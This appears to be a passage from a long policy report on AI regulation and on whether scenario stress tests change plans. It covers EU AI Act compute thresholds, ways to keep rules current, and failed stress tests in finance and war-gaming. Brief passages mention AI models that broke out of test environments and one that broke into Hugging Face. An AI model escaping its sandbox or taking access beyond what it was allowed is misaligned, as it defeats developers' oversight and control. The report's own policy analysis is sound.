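The right scenario is easy to pick in hindsight, so a fair assessment also has to count false alarms, and the critics of 2021 and 2022 would have caused some. The Future of Life Institute wanted every general-purpose system to undergo an assessment involving an outside body before release. Its examples included AlphaStar and MuZero, which are best known for playing StarCraft and board games, and its proposed definition might also have covered ordinary translation software. The institute was right about the gap, but its proposal would have required outside checks on programs that posed little danger.

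A test could also have erred in the other direction. Chatham House, a British think tank, advises policymakers who assume steady AI progress to consider what harm their policy might do if progress flattens. The advice is sensible, but in 2021 a scenario in which progress flattened would have made the Slovenian exemption look better.

Suppose a drafting team had listed twenty possible developments in 2021 and written a full set of duties for each. If four had happened by 2026, the other sixteen sets would now be useless or harmful. The team should therefore have compared how much of a burden each fix would impose if the development never came. If systems with no single purpose had stayed rare, a clause stating who is responsible for them would have imposed almost no burden, while compulsory outside assessment would have imposed a heavy one. The evidence available in 2021 justified the clause,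 but probably not the assessments.

### Why legislators chose computing power

Once the EU had decided to regulate general-purpose models, it needed a way to identify the most dangerous ones. Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, and California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

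Computing power was a reasonable basis for a threshold. Models had improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Such a threshold also exempts most small companies because large training runs are expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million.

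A common estimate of training computation, C, multiplies six by the number of weights the model uses at each step, N, and the number of words or word fragments in its training data, D. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments:

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with comparatively little extra training. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports that DeepSeek's success led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

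Developers can now get the same capability from less training, partly because of better algorithms and data and partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up many of the large one's abilities without the original training run. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed distillation by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

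Reasoning at run time further weakens the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, six weeks after the EU AI Act came into force. The model gives better answers when it works on a problem for longer, but a threshold based on training compute doesn't count that work. Developers can use run-time reasoning to avoid a rule deliberately, but it makes the threshold a less accurate measure of capability even if nobody does.

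### Raise the threshold or lower it?

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

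Whether the number should go up or down depends on its purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, while the largest training runs quadruple. A threshold that started at 10^25 would after three years have to be one of these:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{2^3} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{24} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 10^{25} \times 4^3 = 6.4 \times 10^{26}$$

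The lower threshold keeps covering models as capable as those the drafters worried about, while the higher one keeps covering only the models closest to the frontier. They differ by a factor of about 500, so no single threshold can do both. The Act calls for updates that "reflect the state of the art", which favours the higher threshold. But a model that could help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out.

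Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and that tests of what those models can do should determine how regulators treat them. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the developers of those models lose only some time and money. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, which may go unexamined. The Commission can use other criteria to designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but California's law has no equivalent provision.

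A first filter also needs a second stage with enough staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. If thirty models passed the threshold, the unit would have about one person per model. Uuk describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

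A stress test in 2023 could have found every technical weakness described here. Distillation had been a standard technique since 2015, and in 2021 a researcher had used the board game Hex to show that a program could make up for less training by searching for longer during play. The drafters already knew part of this, because they named algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold and gave the Commission the power to amend it.

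They would have learned more from a scenario in which the Commission was slow to use that power. The American threshold lasted less than fifteen months because of an election, which a test limited to technology would not have covered either.

The technical test could also have misled them. If they had included a scenario in which training runs stopped growing, they might have concluded that a threshold of 10^25 would catch very few models and set it much lower, which would have left the evaluation unit with many more models to handle.

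### Ways to update a rule

Legislators already have several ways to keep a rule current, and each has a cost.

| Device | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | The Commission can change the EU compute threshold | Officials can move a line that companies had planned around |
| Review date | A Californian agency must recommend updated definitions every year | Legislators can ignore the advice |
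| Expiry clause | The US guarantee for terrorism insurance | Protection can lapse during a political deadlock |
| Duty framed by outcome | The EU ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes | Companies can't be sure in advance what is enough |
| Start date tied to a condition | The Commission's first plan for delaying the high-risk rules | Nobody knows when the duties will begin |

Using delegated power is much faster than passing a new law, and the EU version keeps some democratic control. Parliament or the Council can object to a change within three months, extendable by three more, and either can revoke the power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either objects. Parliament and the Council therefore have several ways to stop the Commission from acting too boldly, but it is harder to make the Commission act at all.

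An expiry clause forces legislators to act if they want to keep a rule. Congress let the terrorism insurance guarantee lapse for almost two weeks in January 2015 before renewing it. The lapse did limited damage, but a similar gap in an AI safety law could come during a takeoff. Companies might also put off complying if they expected the law to expire soon.

The new deepfake ban, for example, frames a duty by outcome. It covers systems whose makers intend them to produce the banned images, and those that foreseeably and repeatedly do so without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Regulators judge those safeguards partly against the state of the art, so the standard should rise as better filters appear. This standard is harder for a small developer to follow than a fixed number, because the developer may not know whether its filter is adequate until a regulator decides.

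The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards were ready, or by a final date at the latest. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that legislators chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan, and they avoid giving companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. But if most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will have to choose between another delay and duties that companies don't know how to meet.

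Governments can also write an amendment before they need it. Chatham House recommends this for AI crises and gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in cooling. An American-led draft on phasing them out was ready years before countries agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and this early draft made the final agreement faster. The Commission could do the same with its threshold by publishing a draft amendment and the condition for adopting it. Companies would know what change to expect, and Parliament and the Council could still object.

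### Rules that aged well

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has worked better for AI than the 2021 proposal did. It prohibits practices that materially distort an average consumer's economic behaviour, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the proposed ban on manipulative AI added little to it. The directive concerns how a business treats its customers, so it applies whether the business uses a salesperson or a chatbot. It doesn't cover manipulation outside commerce, such as in politics.

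The AI Act's power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models has started well. The Commission is using it to ask about models that broke out of their test environments, an accident few people were planning for in 2021. The power applies to these providers whatever kind of accident happens, so it didn't need an amendment. But it has been enforceable for only four months, and the Commission has not yet shown what it will do with the answers.

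Both rules are broad, and a broad rule can survive simply because nothing is ever decided under it. But these two have specific consequences. A court can rule that a sales practice was unfair, and the Commission can fine a company that doesn't answer its questions.

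## Whether stress tests change decisions

Officials can notice a gap in a plan without closing it, as the early drafts of the EU's AI Act showed. To find out whether stress tests change decisions, researchers can run experiments on the testing step or study organisations that have tested real plans. Experiments can compare people who used scenarios with people who didn't, but they mostly measure opinions rather than decisions. Organisations' records cover real decisions but seldom show what would have happened without the test.

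### Three workshops on freight transport

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied something very close to wind-tunnelling. They ran workshops at three American transport agencies that wanted advice on investments for the next thirty years, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The participants included freight company owners, transport executives and government planners. The agencies told them their evaluations would inform real plans.

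A few days before each workshop, the experts filled in a questionnaire about the investments. Phadnis and colleagues then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed what the region would need, and evaluated the investments under it. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The experts then answered the questionnaire again. Later that day, all the groups met, compared their evaluations, and answered it a third time.

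| | State transport department | Ocean port | Federal transport agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experts judged | 16 investments | 15 investments | Strategies for 13 types of infrastructure |
| Judgements compared before and after all scenarios | 343 | 285 | 351 |
| Main result | 55% changed | 70% changed | Choices of the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

The first two percentages count any shift in confidence as a change, not only reversals. They include, for example, an expert who recommended a new rail line both times but went from "highly certain" to "somewhat certain". At the state department, the number of "yes" recommendations fell from 274 to 249, so at least 25 judgements, or 7% of the total, went from yes to no. The number of reversals may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

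Phadnis and colleagues also had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone who attended. People often give slightly different answers when they face the same hard question twice, and nobody knows how many of these answers would have changed without a workshop. Suppose a share n of judgements would have changed anyway and the workshop independently changes a share s. The share that differs between the questionnaires is then

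$$1-(1-n)(1-s)$$

If n is 40%, the workshop changed 25% of judgements at the state department and 49% at the port. If n is 50%, those figures fall to 10% and 39%. The port's higher total doesn't show that its workshop worked better, because its questionnaire had seven levels of confidence instead of four and so picked up smaller inconsistencies.

Average confidence at the port was 0.81 both before and after using scenarios, which counts against the idea that scenarios cure overconfidence. Two earlier experiments with students had conflicting results. In one, MBA students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, while in the other, psychology undergraduates became more confident than a control group.

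### Opinions that follow the scenario

The direction of the changes is better evidence that the workshops had an effect, because random inconsistency wouldn't favour the investments that suited an expert's assigned scenario. At the port, 47% of changes after the first scenario were in an investment's favour. The figure was 63% for investments the expert's group had judged useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had judged wasteful. However, some experts may have been following their colleagues instead of the scenario, since they had just heard the group's reasons.

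This result is somewhat worrying. The questionnaire asked what the agency should do over the next thirty years, not what would suit the scenario. Experts who drew one scenario at random learned nothing about how likely it was, but they still tended to move towards the investments that suited it.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, describes a related experiment that did include a group without scenarios. The other groups saw optimistic scenarios, pessimistic ones or both. Those who saw only pessimistic scenarios lowered their forecasts the most. A minister who reads a single story about an AI takeoff might similarly become keener on emergency powers without any new evidence that takeoff is coming. The Government Office for Science workshop also gives each group one scenario, so nobody should make a decision before its final joint discussion.

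Experts were less likely to change the judgements they were most confident in. At the state department, 36% of judgements held with the highest confidence changed after one scenario, compared with about 70% of the rest. This is partly an artefact, because someone at the top of the scale can't become more confident. But the people who wrote a plan are often its most confident supporters, so a test may have the least effect on them, even though they most need to hear the result.

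The federal workshop comes closest to testing the choice between a fixed plan and an adaptive one. Its 27 experts chose among four strategies for each type of infrastructure, from building specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later. Support for the most flexible strategy rose from 7% to 11%, and support for the next most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. But the questionnaire pointed out how flexible each strategy was, and after a day of discussing uncertain futures, an expert could easily guess which answer sounded wise. The significance tests also treated the 351 judgements as independent, although they came from only 27 people. I still expect some real effect, but its size is uncertain.

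None of the experts had to answer for the outcome, and the study measured their advice, not what the agencies went on to build.

### Scenarios compared with forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) includes the comparison that the transport workshops lacked. Participants recommended a policy for a fishery with economic and environmental goals. They all used a computer tool to explore the options, but some saw the uncertainty as a set of scenarios and others as forecasts.

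Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, gave more detail in a talk that Maven's Notebook covered in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two displays. Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and five of those were also robust. Both groups explored the options in similar ways and found policies with high expected value equally often, but the scenario group chose the robust ones more often. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the scenario group's attention to the worst cases. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it, even though only their display gave probabilities.

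Someone picking at random from the 18 good policies would have chosen a robust one 28% of the time. Gong and colleagues report in their abstract that the scenario group chose robust policies "significantly more frequently", which means the difference was probably not due to chance. The difference may still have been small, since with enough participants even a rise from 28% to 33% could be significant.

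The fishery was also an easy case, because five policies were both robust and high in expected value. In the invented licensing table, the policy with the best worst case had the lowest expected value. Drawing a planner's attention to worst cases there could lead them to choose a policy with a lower expected value, and whether that choice was better would depend on their view of takeoff.

The project's main measure was originally going to be how often participants discovered a successful adaptive policy that wasn't among their initial options, according to the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' research plan, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. The published result is instead about which policies people chose. Since both groups explored similarly, it is much better evidence that scenarios help people choose policies than that they help people invent them. For AI policy, inventing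 options may matter more, because a test can show that every option being considered fails.

In *Scenarios Emergent!*, Lempert (2017) cites the fishery experiment as support for using computers to select scenarios. The experiment does not justify this, because it compared scenarios with forecasts and did not test computer-selected scenarios against ones written by people.

In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015), Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues studied computer-derived scenarios through two experiments and interviews with experts. An algorithm can often describe a plan's failures more simply and accurately by merging several uncertain inputs into one. Users preferred the merged versions mainly when the inputs were similar in kind. For AI, merging the number of leading developers with the number of countries they work in might make sense to an official,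 but merging takeoff speed with public trust probably would not.

The experts interviewed found traditional scenarios easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs and making choices. This suggests using both, but the interviews only recorded what experts found useful, and people can like a method that doesn't help them. *Forecasting* notes that decision-makers like scenarios even though researchers disagree about whether scenarios improve forecasts.

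Few other experiments exist. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. Some researchers object that laboratory experiments leave out the complexity that makes strategy difficult. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the world is complex but think experiments can still help, especially if researchers test the same idea in different settings instead of only repeating one set-up. Researchers could run the fishery comparison again with officials and a draft licensing law, instead of assuming that the result would be the same.

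### What changed on the Colorado River

The best-documented simulated stress test of a real plan concerns the Colorado River, which provides water to nearly 40 million people. In 2010, seven American states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which jointly manage the river, began to study whether the river could meet the states' needs until 2060. The bureau had RAND try out Robust Decision Making, a method that searches simulated futures for those in which a plan fails, and then adopted it for the main study.

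The analysts ran the existing management plan through 23,508 futures, which combined assumptions about climate, demand and reservoir operations. Arizona, California and Nevada risked shortages if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Both conditions already appeared in the historical record.

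People from the region then put together four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One package focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. The third combined the first two, and the fourth contained only the measures they shared. In futures where the river declined, the third package did well at preventing shortages, but it could cost up to $7.5 billion a year and included measures that some participants might never accept.

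The study can be linked to two decisions. The bureau changed how it analysed the river, and the states and the bureau went ahead with developing the measures that carried the least regret. The second claim comes from analysts who work with the method and cite a 2015 report by the bureau. They do not claim that the states adopted a whole package or that the simulation's triggers bind anyone. Those triggers depended on the levels of two reservoirs and the previous five years of river flow.

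Even the second decision is hard to attribute to the test. The measures with the least regret tend to be the ones few people oppose, so the states might have chosen many of them anyway. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency is a clearer example because it already had a water plan and changed it after RAND tested it, although this account also comes from RAND.

The Colorado study found that none of the packages would be enough in many of the driest futures. In a follow-up study, Evan Bloom calculated that the region would need more drastic steps, such as water markets or new pricing, if the chance of a severe decline were roughly 30% or higher. Lempert presents a map of these probabilities, which planners can use to see which strategy their own expectations favour. But the map doesn't commit anyone to act, and the documented response was to start with the measures that were easiest to defend.

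### Why scenario work often fails to reach policy

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies of scenario planning, found that managers may reject a scenario if it describes a threat for which they have no workable response. Lempert and researchers at RAND Europe, who did the underlying work, found "little compelling evidence" for the significant claims that people often make about scenarios.

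The review gives several other reasons why good scenarios have no effect on policy. The information may be irrelevant to the decision, or the people with power may not support the exercise. Governments also divide their work among departments with different goals, so a scenario team may not have one clear client. In AI policy, for example, a single test of chip controls could concern trade, defence, science and energy officials. If none of them is in charge of the decision, each can take an interest in the result but leave others to act on it.

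The people running an exercise can disagree about what it means. At a Dutch planning institute, researchers who observed one project found three contradictory interpretations of the axes that defined its scenarios. The team still produced several publications, which treated the axes differently.

The European Environment Agency review also concludes that the main effects often come from helping to develop scenarios, not from reading the published result. This is a problem for a government office that writes scenarios centrally and hands them to other departments. The office can involve those departments earlier, but an official who helped write a scenario may then be reluctant to admit that it is unsuitable for testing a particular policy.

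A 2001 study of British water companies and IT consultancies found that those using scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may simply be more likely to do scenario planning. The review found no study that went back to organisations after a scenario exercise and thoroughly checked whether their strategies had proved robust.

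Officials can also have a set of scenarios and still plan for only one. *Lost in Projection* examines climate risk assessments and finds that 17 decisions, or 71%, rested on a single future. In 60% of the documents behind those decisions, the planners had picked that future from a set of scenarios. Several chose the same high-emissions scenario. Planning for that scenario may be a sensible precaution for a sea wall, but it doesn't test the plan against other futures. Counting the documents that mention scenarios would therefore overestimate how many tests took place.

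*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. It recommends asking how AI timelines or capabilities would change under different investments or diplomatic strategies. For an official deciding whether to fund verification, an estimate of how much sooner the funding would get inspectors ready is more useful than a predicted date for AGI.

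### AI plans that a test changed

Public accounts describe three AI stress tests that changed what somebody recommended:

| Test | What changed | Who reports it | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Futures Project drafted a scenario with a pause | Verification research moved earlier in its plan and up its policy priorities | The project | None known |
| Marsh traced US policy proposals through a scenario | Two priorities survived and many other proposals did not | Marsh | None known |
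| CFG scored measures against five scenarios | A longlist of over forty became a list of twenty | CFG | None known |

Only the first is clearly a change to an existing plan. Harack's similar conclusion about verification doesn't confirm that writing the scenario changed anyone's mind on the project. Marsh and CFG used their tests to select recommendations, and neither describes an earlier plan that the test overturned. All three advise other people and can't themselves pass a law or decide how a company trains its models.

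Strictly counted, stress tests are therefore known to have changed one plan, and no decision by a government or an AI developer. Internal papers may well record other cases. The British government's AI scenarios, the Canadian workshop and the G7's cyberattack exercise don't count, because none of the published accounts mentions an AI policy that changed as a result.

Events have had a more visible effect on developers. OpenAI extended its monitoring after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, and it paused some training when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. The first response followed an accident and the second followed an assessment of a model, so neither came from stress-testing a plan. In both cases the company faced a specific problem that it could not easily put off, whereas developers can usually postpone acting on a workshop result.

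### Why nobody can give a rate

One case out of three, or one out of a hundred, would be a meaningless success rate, because nobody knows how many tests have taken place. Tests that changed nothing seldom lead to a publication. Suppose p is the true share of tests that change a plan, a is the chance that such a test becomes public, and b is the chance that a test with no effect does. The share of public tests that changed something is

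$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If 10% of stress tests change a plan, and organisations publish half of those but only 5% of the rest, then about 53% of published tests will be ones that changed a plan.

Secrecy could produce the opposite error. A company might publicise a test that its policy passed and hide one that exposed a serious fault. If 40% of tests change a plan, but organisations publish only 5% of those and 20% of the others, only about 14% of published tests will have changed a plan. Both biases are plausible for AI, so it isn't clear whether the public record overstates or understates how often tests change plans.

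The other difficulty is that few organisations record their plans before a test. Without that record, a team can remember a plan as less settled than it was and say the test helped shape it. It can also forget an early doubt and credit the test with a change it was already going to make.

A high rate of changed plans wouldn't necessarily be a good sign either. A sound plan should pass most tests unchanged, and the transport experts' judgements shifted towards whichever scenario they had been given. An organisation would therefore need to know whether its changes were improvements, and it may not find out for years.

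### Records that would give one

Before each test, an organisation could write a one-page record of the current plan, the alternatives, who will decide and by what date. Each decision-maker would privately note which option they would choose that day, how confident they were, and what result would change their mind. For example, an official might write that the 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents should stay unless it fails in at least two scenarios for different reasons.

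The same people would answer again after the test. A year later, somebody outside the team would check what had happened to the budget or the legal text, because people can change their advice without changing the decision. The organisation should also make a record at the start of each test, so that tests with no effect are still counted.

To find out which changes a stress test caused, a ministry would need a comparison group. If it had many draft measures, it could randomly choose half to test in spring and test the rest in autumn. In summer, it could compare how many measures had changed in each half. The untested half would show how often officials revise their plans anyway, and every measure would still be tested eventually. If 10% of untested measures change and testing raises that to 30%, the ministry would need about 60 measures in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the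 difference. Few AI teams make that many decisions, so several departments or countries would probably have to pool their results.

*A history of futures* reviewed all the Dutch national water policy documents and the main studies, and drew on the researchers' own experience of taking part. It assessed whether the scenarios covered enough of the knowable uncertainty to support robust decisions, and what people had learned. Neither finding establishes whether a scenario changed a decision, but a long record of successive plans at least lets researchers look for such changes without an experiment.

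Somebody also has to read the records. The European Environment Agency review includes a proposal for credible watchdogs to monitor how governments respond to forecasts, and a national audit office could do the same for stress tests. Companies would be harder to persuade, because a note saying that a test exposed a serious danger could later be used as evidence in court. They might agree to give their records to an outside body that publishes only totals, such as how many tests were run and how many led to a change. Those totals would be enough to calculate how often tests lead to changes, though outsiders would have to trust the body to judge what counted as a change.

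## Stress tests that confirm the plan their authors prefer

A plan that passes a stress test unchanged may be sound, or the test may have been too weak to find its faults. Even when nobody cheats, a test can produce false robustness, meaning that the plan appears to hold up across futures but the test could not have exposed its failure.

### Six ways for a weak plan to pass

Suppose the officials who drafted a 72-hour rule for reporting AI incidents also test it. If they choose the scenarios after writing the rule, they will tend to pick futures they already had in mind. If they rate the rule themselves, they will remember every argument for it. They might reword it as "timely reporting", which is too vague to fail in any scenario. If they never decided what would count as failure, they can call a bad result something to monitor. And they may leave out a future their minister wouldn't want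 to read about, such as one where the regulator loses most of its staff.

The sixth fault, which is harder to notice, is that scenarios that look different may share an assumption, such as that developers always realise when an incident has happened. If developers often miss incidents, the 72 hours will often never start, and no scenario in the set would show this.

A short calculation shows how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose a plan fails in 30% of plausible futures. If a team draws five scenarios independently from those futures, the plan passes all five with probability

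$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

If the five scenarios make the same assumption about whatever determines whether the plan succeeds, they amount to one scenario, and the plan has a 0.7 probability of passing all five. Of forty such plans, 28 would pass this test, compared with about seven that would pass by luck if the scenarios were independent.

Now add forty stronger plans that each fail in only 5% of futures.

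| | Five independent scenarios | Five versions of one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Weak plans that pass, out of 40 | 7 | 28 |
| Strong plans that pass, out of 40 | 31 | 38 |
| Share of passing plans that are strong | 82% | 58% |

Half of the plans were strong to begin with, so the team has learned hardly anything from the second test. Adding more scenarios of the same kind won't help. A weak plan would have a 4% chance of passing nine independent scenarios but a 70% chance of passing nine versions of one scenario.

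Real teams choose their scenarios rather than drawing them at random, so they will do better than these figures if they look for hard cases and worse if they look for cases that favor their plan.

### Twenty-four passes before a rescue

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy or guarantee American home loans, passed a government stress test for 24 quarters in a row. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), began applying the test in 2002. To pass, a company needed enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, to survive ten bad years, plus a 30% margin. Three prominent economists, writing in the Fannie Mae Papers series, concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met this standard was "effectively zero". In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and the US Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

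Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the main part of the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* to find out what went wrong. OFHEO used two paths for interest rates but only one for house prices, which it copied from one southern region's prices between 1984 and 1993. In that scenario, prices rose slightly for the first ten quarters and later fell 11% from their peak, compared with an actual fall of 18%. The scenario was therefore mildest during a new mortgage's first few years, when default is most likely.

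OFHEO also assumed that borrowers would keep behaving as they had. It estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Actual defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted.

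The test also left out future lending. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 couldn't include them.

The 24 passes were therefore closer to one pass repeated 24 times. Frame and colleagues calculate that a re-estimated model would have shown a shortfall three quarters earlier. With the actual price fall and better data on borrowers, the shortfall would have appeared in late 2006, nearly two years before the rescue.

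OFHEO has a reasonable defence. Nobody had recorded a national fall in house prices this large, and the credit rating agencies did not foresee it either. The law tied the test to past regional losses and required OFHEO to describe it precisely enough for anyone to reproduce it, which slowed changes. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office advised against including future loans because the assumptions would be "inherently speculative". The companies also had powerful allies in Congress, which set OFHEO's budget.

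Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to imagine an 18% fall in house prices, since a test severe enough to prevent every failure might cost more than it saved. But they rightly criticise the test for assuming that prices would rise at first. OFHEO could have tested an immediate fall without foreseeing the crisis.

### A default that the scenario ruled out

European supervisors tested 91 banks in 2010. *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), from the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, reports that only seven fell below the required 6% capital ratio, and that they needed €3.5 billion between them. In the adverse scenario, the EU economy stagnated in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011, whereas it had actually shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. The committee did not directly test whether banks could run out of cash.

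Two Irish banks, Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks, passed with ratios of 7.1% and 6.5% after the simulated shocks, according to interest.co.nz. But RTÉ reported that the supervisors had assumed Allied Irish's rescue plan would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. By late November both banks were waiting for bailouts from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

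The new European Banking Authority ran a more demanding test in 2011. Its chair presented the results for 90 banks on 15 July (Enria (2011), in *Publication of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test Results*). Based on their end-2010 accounts, 20 banks fell below a 5% threshold on a stricter measure of capital. Eight still fell below it after the authority counted capital raised by April.

Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed easily. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* gives Dexia's capital ratio as 12.1% before the simulated shock and 10.4% after it, more than twice the pass mark. On 10 October, 87 days after the results came out, Belgium, France and Luxembourg decided to restructure Dexia and guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

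Dexia was exposed to European government debt, but the scenario included only some losses on government bonds and no default. Enria described this as consistent with the EU's commitment not to let a member state default. FIRSTonline reports that the authority later told auditors it could not have marked down Dexia's government debt without contradicting statements by the EU Council, where national governments meet.

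The European Court of Auditors found that the banks also calculated the results themselves, and that the authority had 15 people and four months to check them, without direct access to the banks. The auditors concluded that such limits made the results less reliable.

The European Commission replied that markets had worsened since July, and the commissioner responsible said Dexia's trouble was now more a shortage of cash than of capital (Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011)). Both points may be true, but the test hadn't checked whether banks had enough cash either, which was another omission. Enria was more candid, conceding that the test had not reassured markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures" (City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*).

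The problem continued in a milder form in the EU's 2018 bank stress test. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the test excluded some risky banks and did not set a minimum severity for every country. Countries with weaker economies got less severe scenarios, according to EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble*, so a bank there could look healthy because its test was easier.

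### The fleet that came back

In the summer of 2002 the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game with 13,500 personnel, to test new concepts for fighting a war in 2007. The game combined simulations with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy. His forces attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means and defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

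The organisers restored most of the fleet and carried on with the exercise. Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), states that the control staff counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They had arrived at that number by starting from the fewest ships the American side needed to continue.

Restoring the ships was defensible, because otherwise thousands of people would have had little to do for the rest of the game. Other decisions did more damage to the test. The enemy could not start significant attacks at night, although one version of the rules let the American side do so. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave operational orders to his forces. The American side also fired 67 more defensive missiles than it would have owned even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

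The organisers' written standard made it almost impossible for the experiment to fail. It defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept, so the experiment would count as a success even if the concept worked badly and needed changes.

General Kernan, whose command ran the game, defends it in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He describes it as an experiment to test concepts, while Van Riper judged it as an exercise. Transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the staff couldn't wait days for simulated chemical weapons to disperse and forbade the enemy to use them on the landing area.

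Kernan also argues that the ten-minute defeat was partly a modelling error. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, so the software moved the simulated fleet there too, much closer to the enemy than the navy would normally sail. The staff had switched off the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Van Riper's report describes a recheck which found that correcting one flaw in the missile defences would have saved only one cruiser, but this doesn't settle how much the fleet's position mattered.

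Kernan's command put forward only two of its four main concepts, so the game did not lead it to approve everything. But the game couldn't show whether the American concepts would have beaten an opponent who was free to act, because the early defeat was partly due to faulty software and the later successes depended on restrictions that a real enemy would have ignored.

### The same faults in AI tests

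| AI stress test | Safeguards | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' scoring of measures for Europe | Seven people scored separately, with a flag for risky measures | All seven worked for the centre |
| Poudyal's audit of university rules | Scenarios and scoring rules fixed in advance, failures published | One person scored every case |
| AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* | Full story open to critics, with published odds of the deal collapsing | The authors of the plan wrote the future it faced |
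| Government Office for Science workshop | Groups may not change a scenario to rescue a policy | People responsible for the policy rate it |

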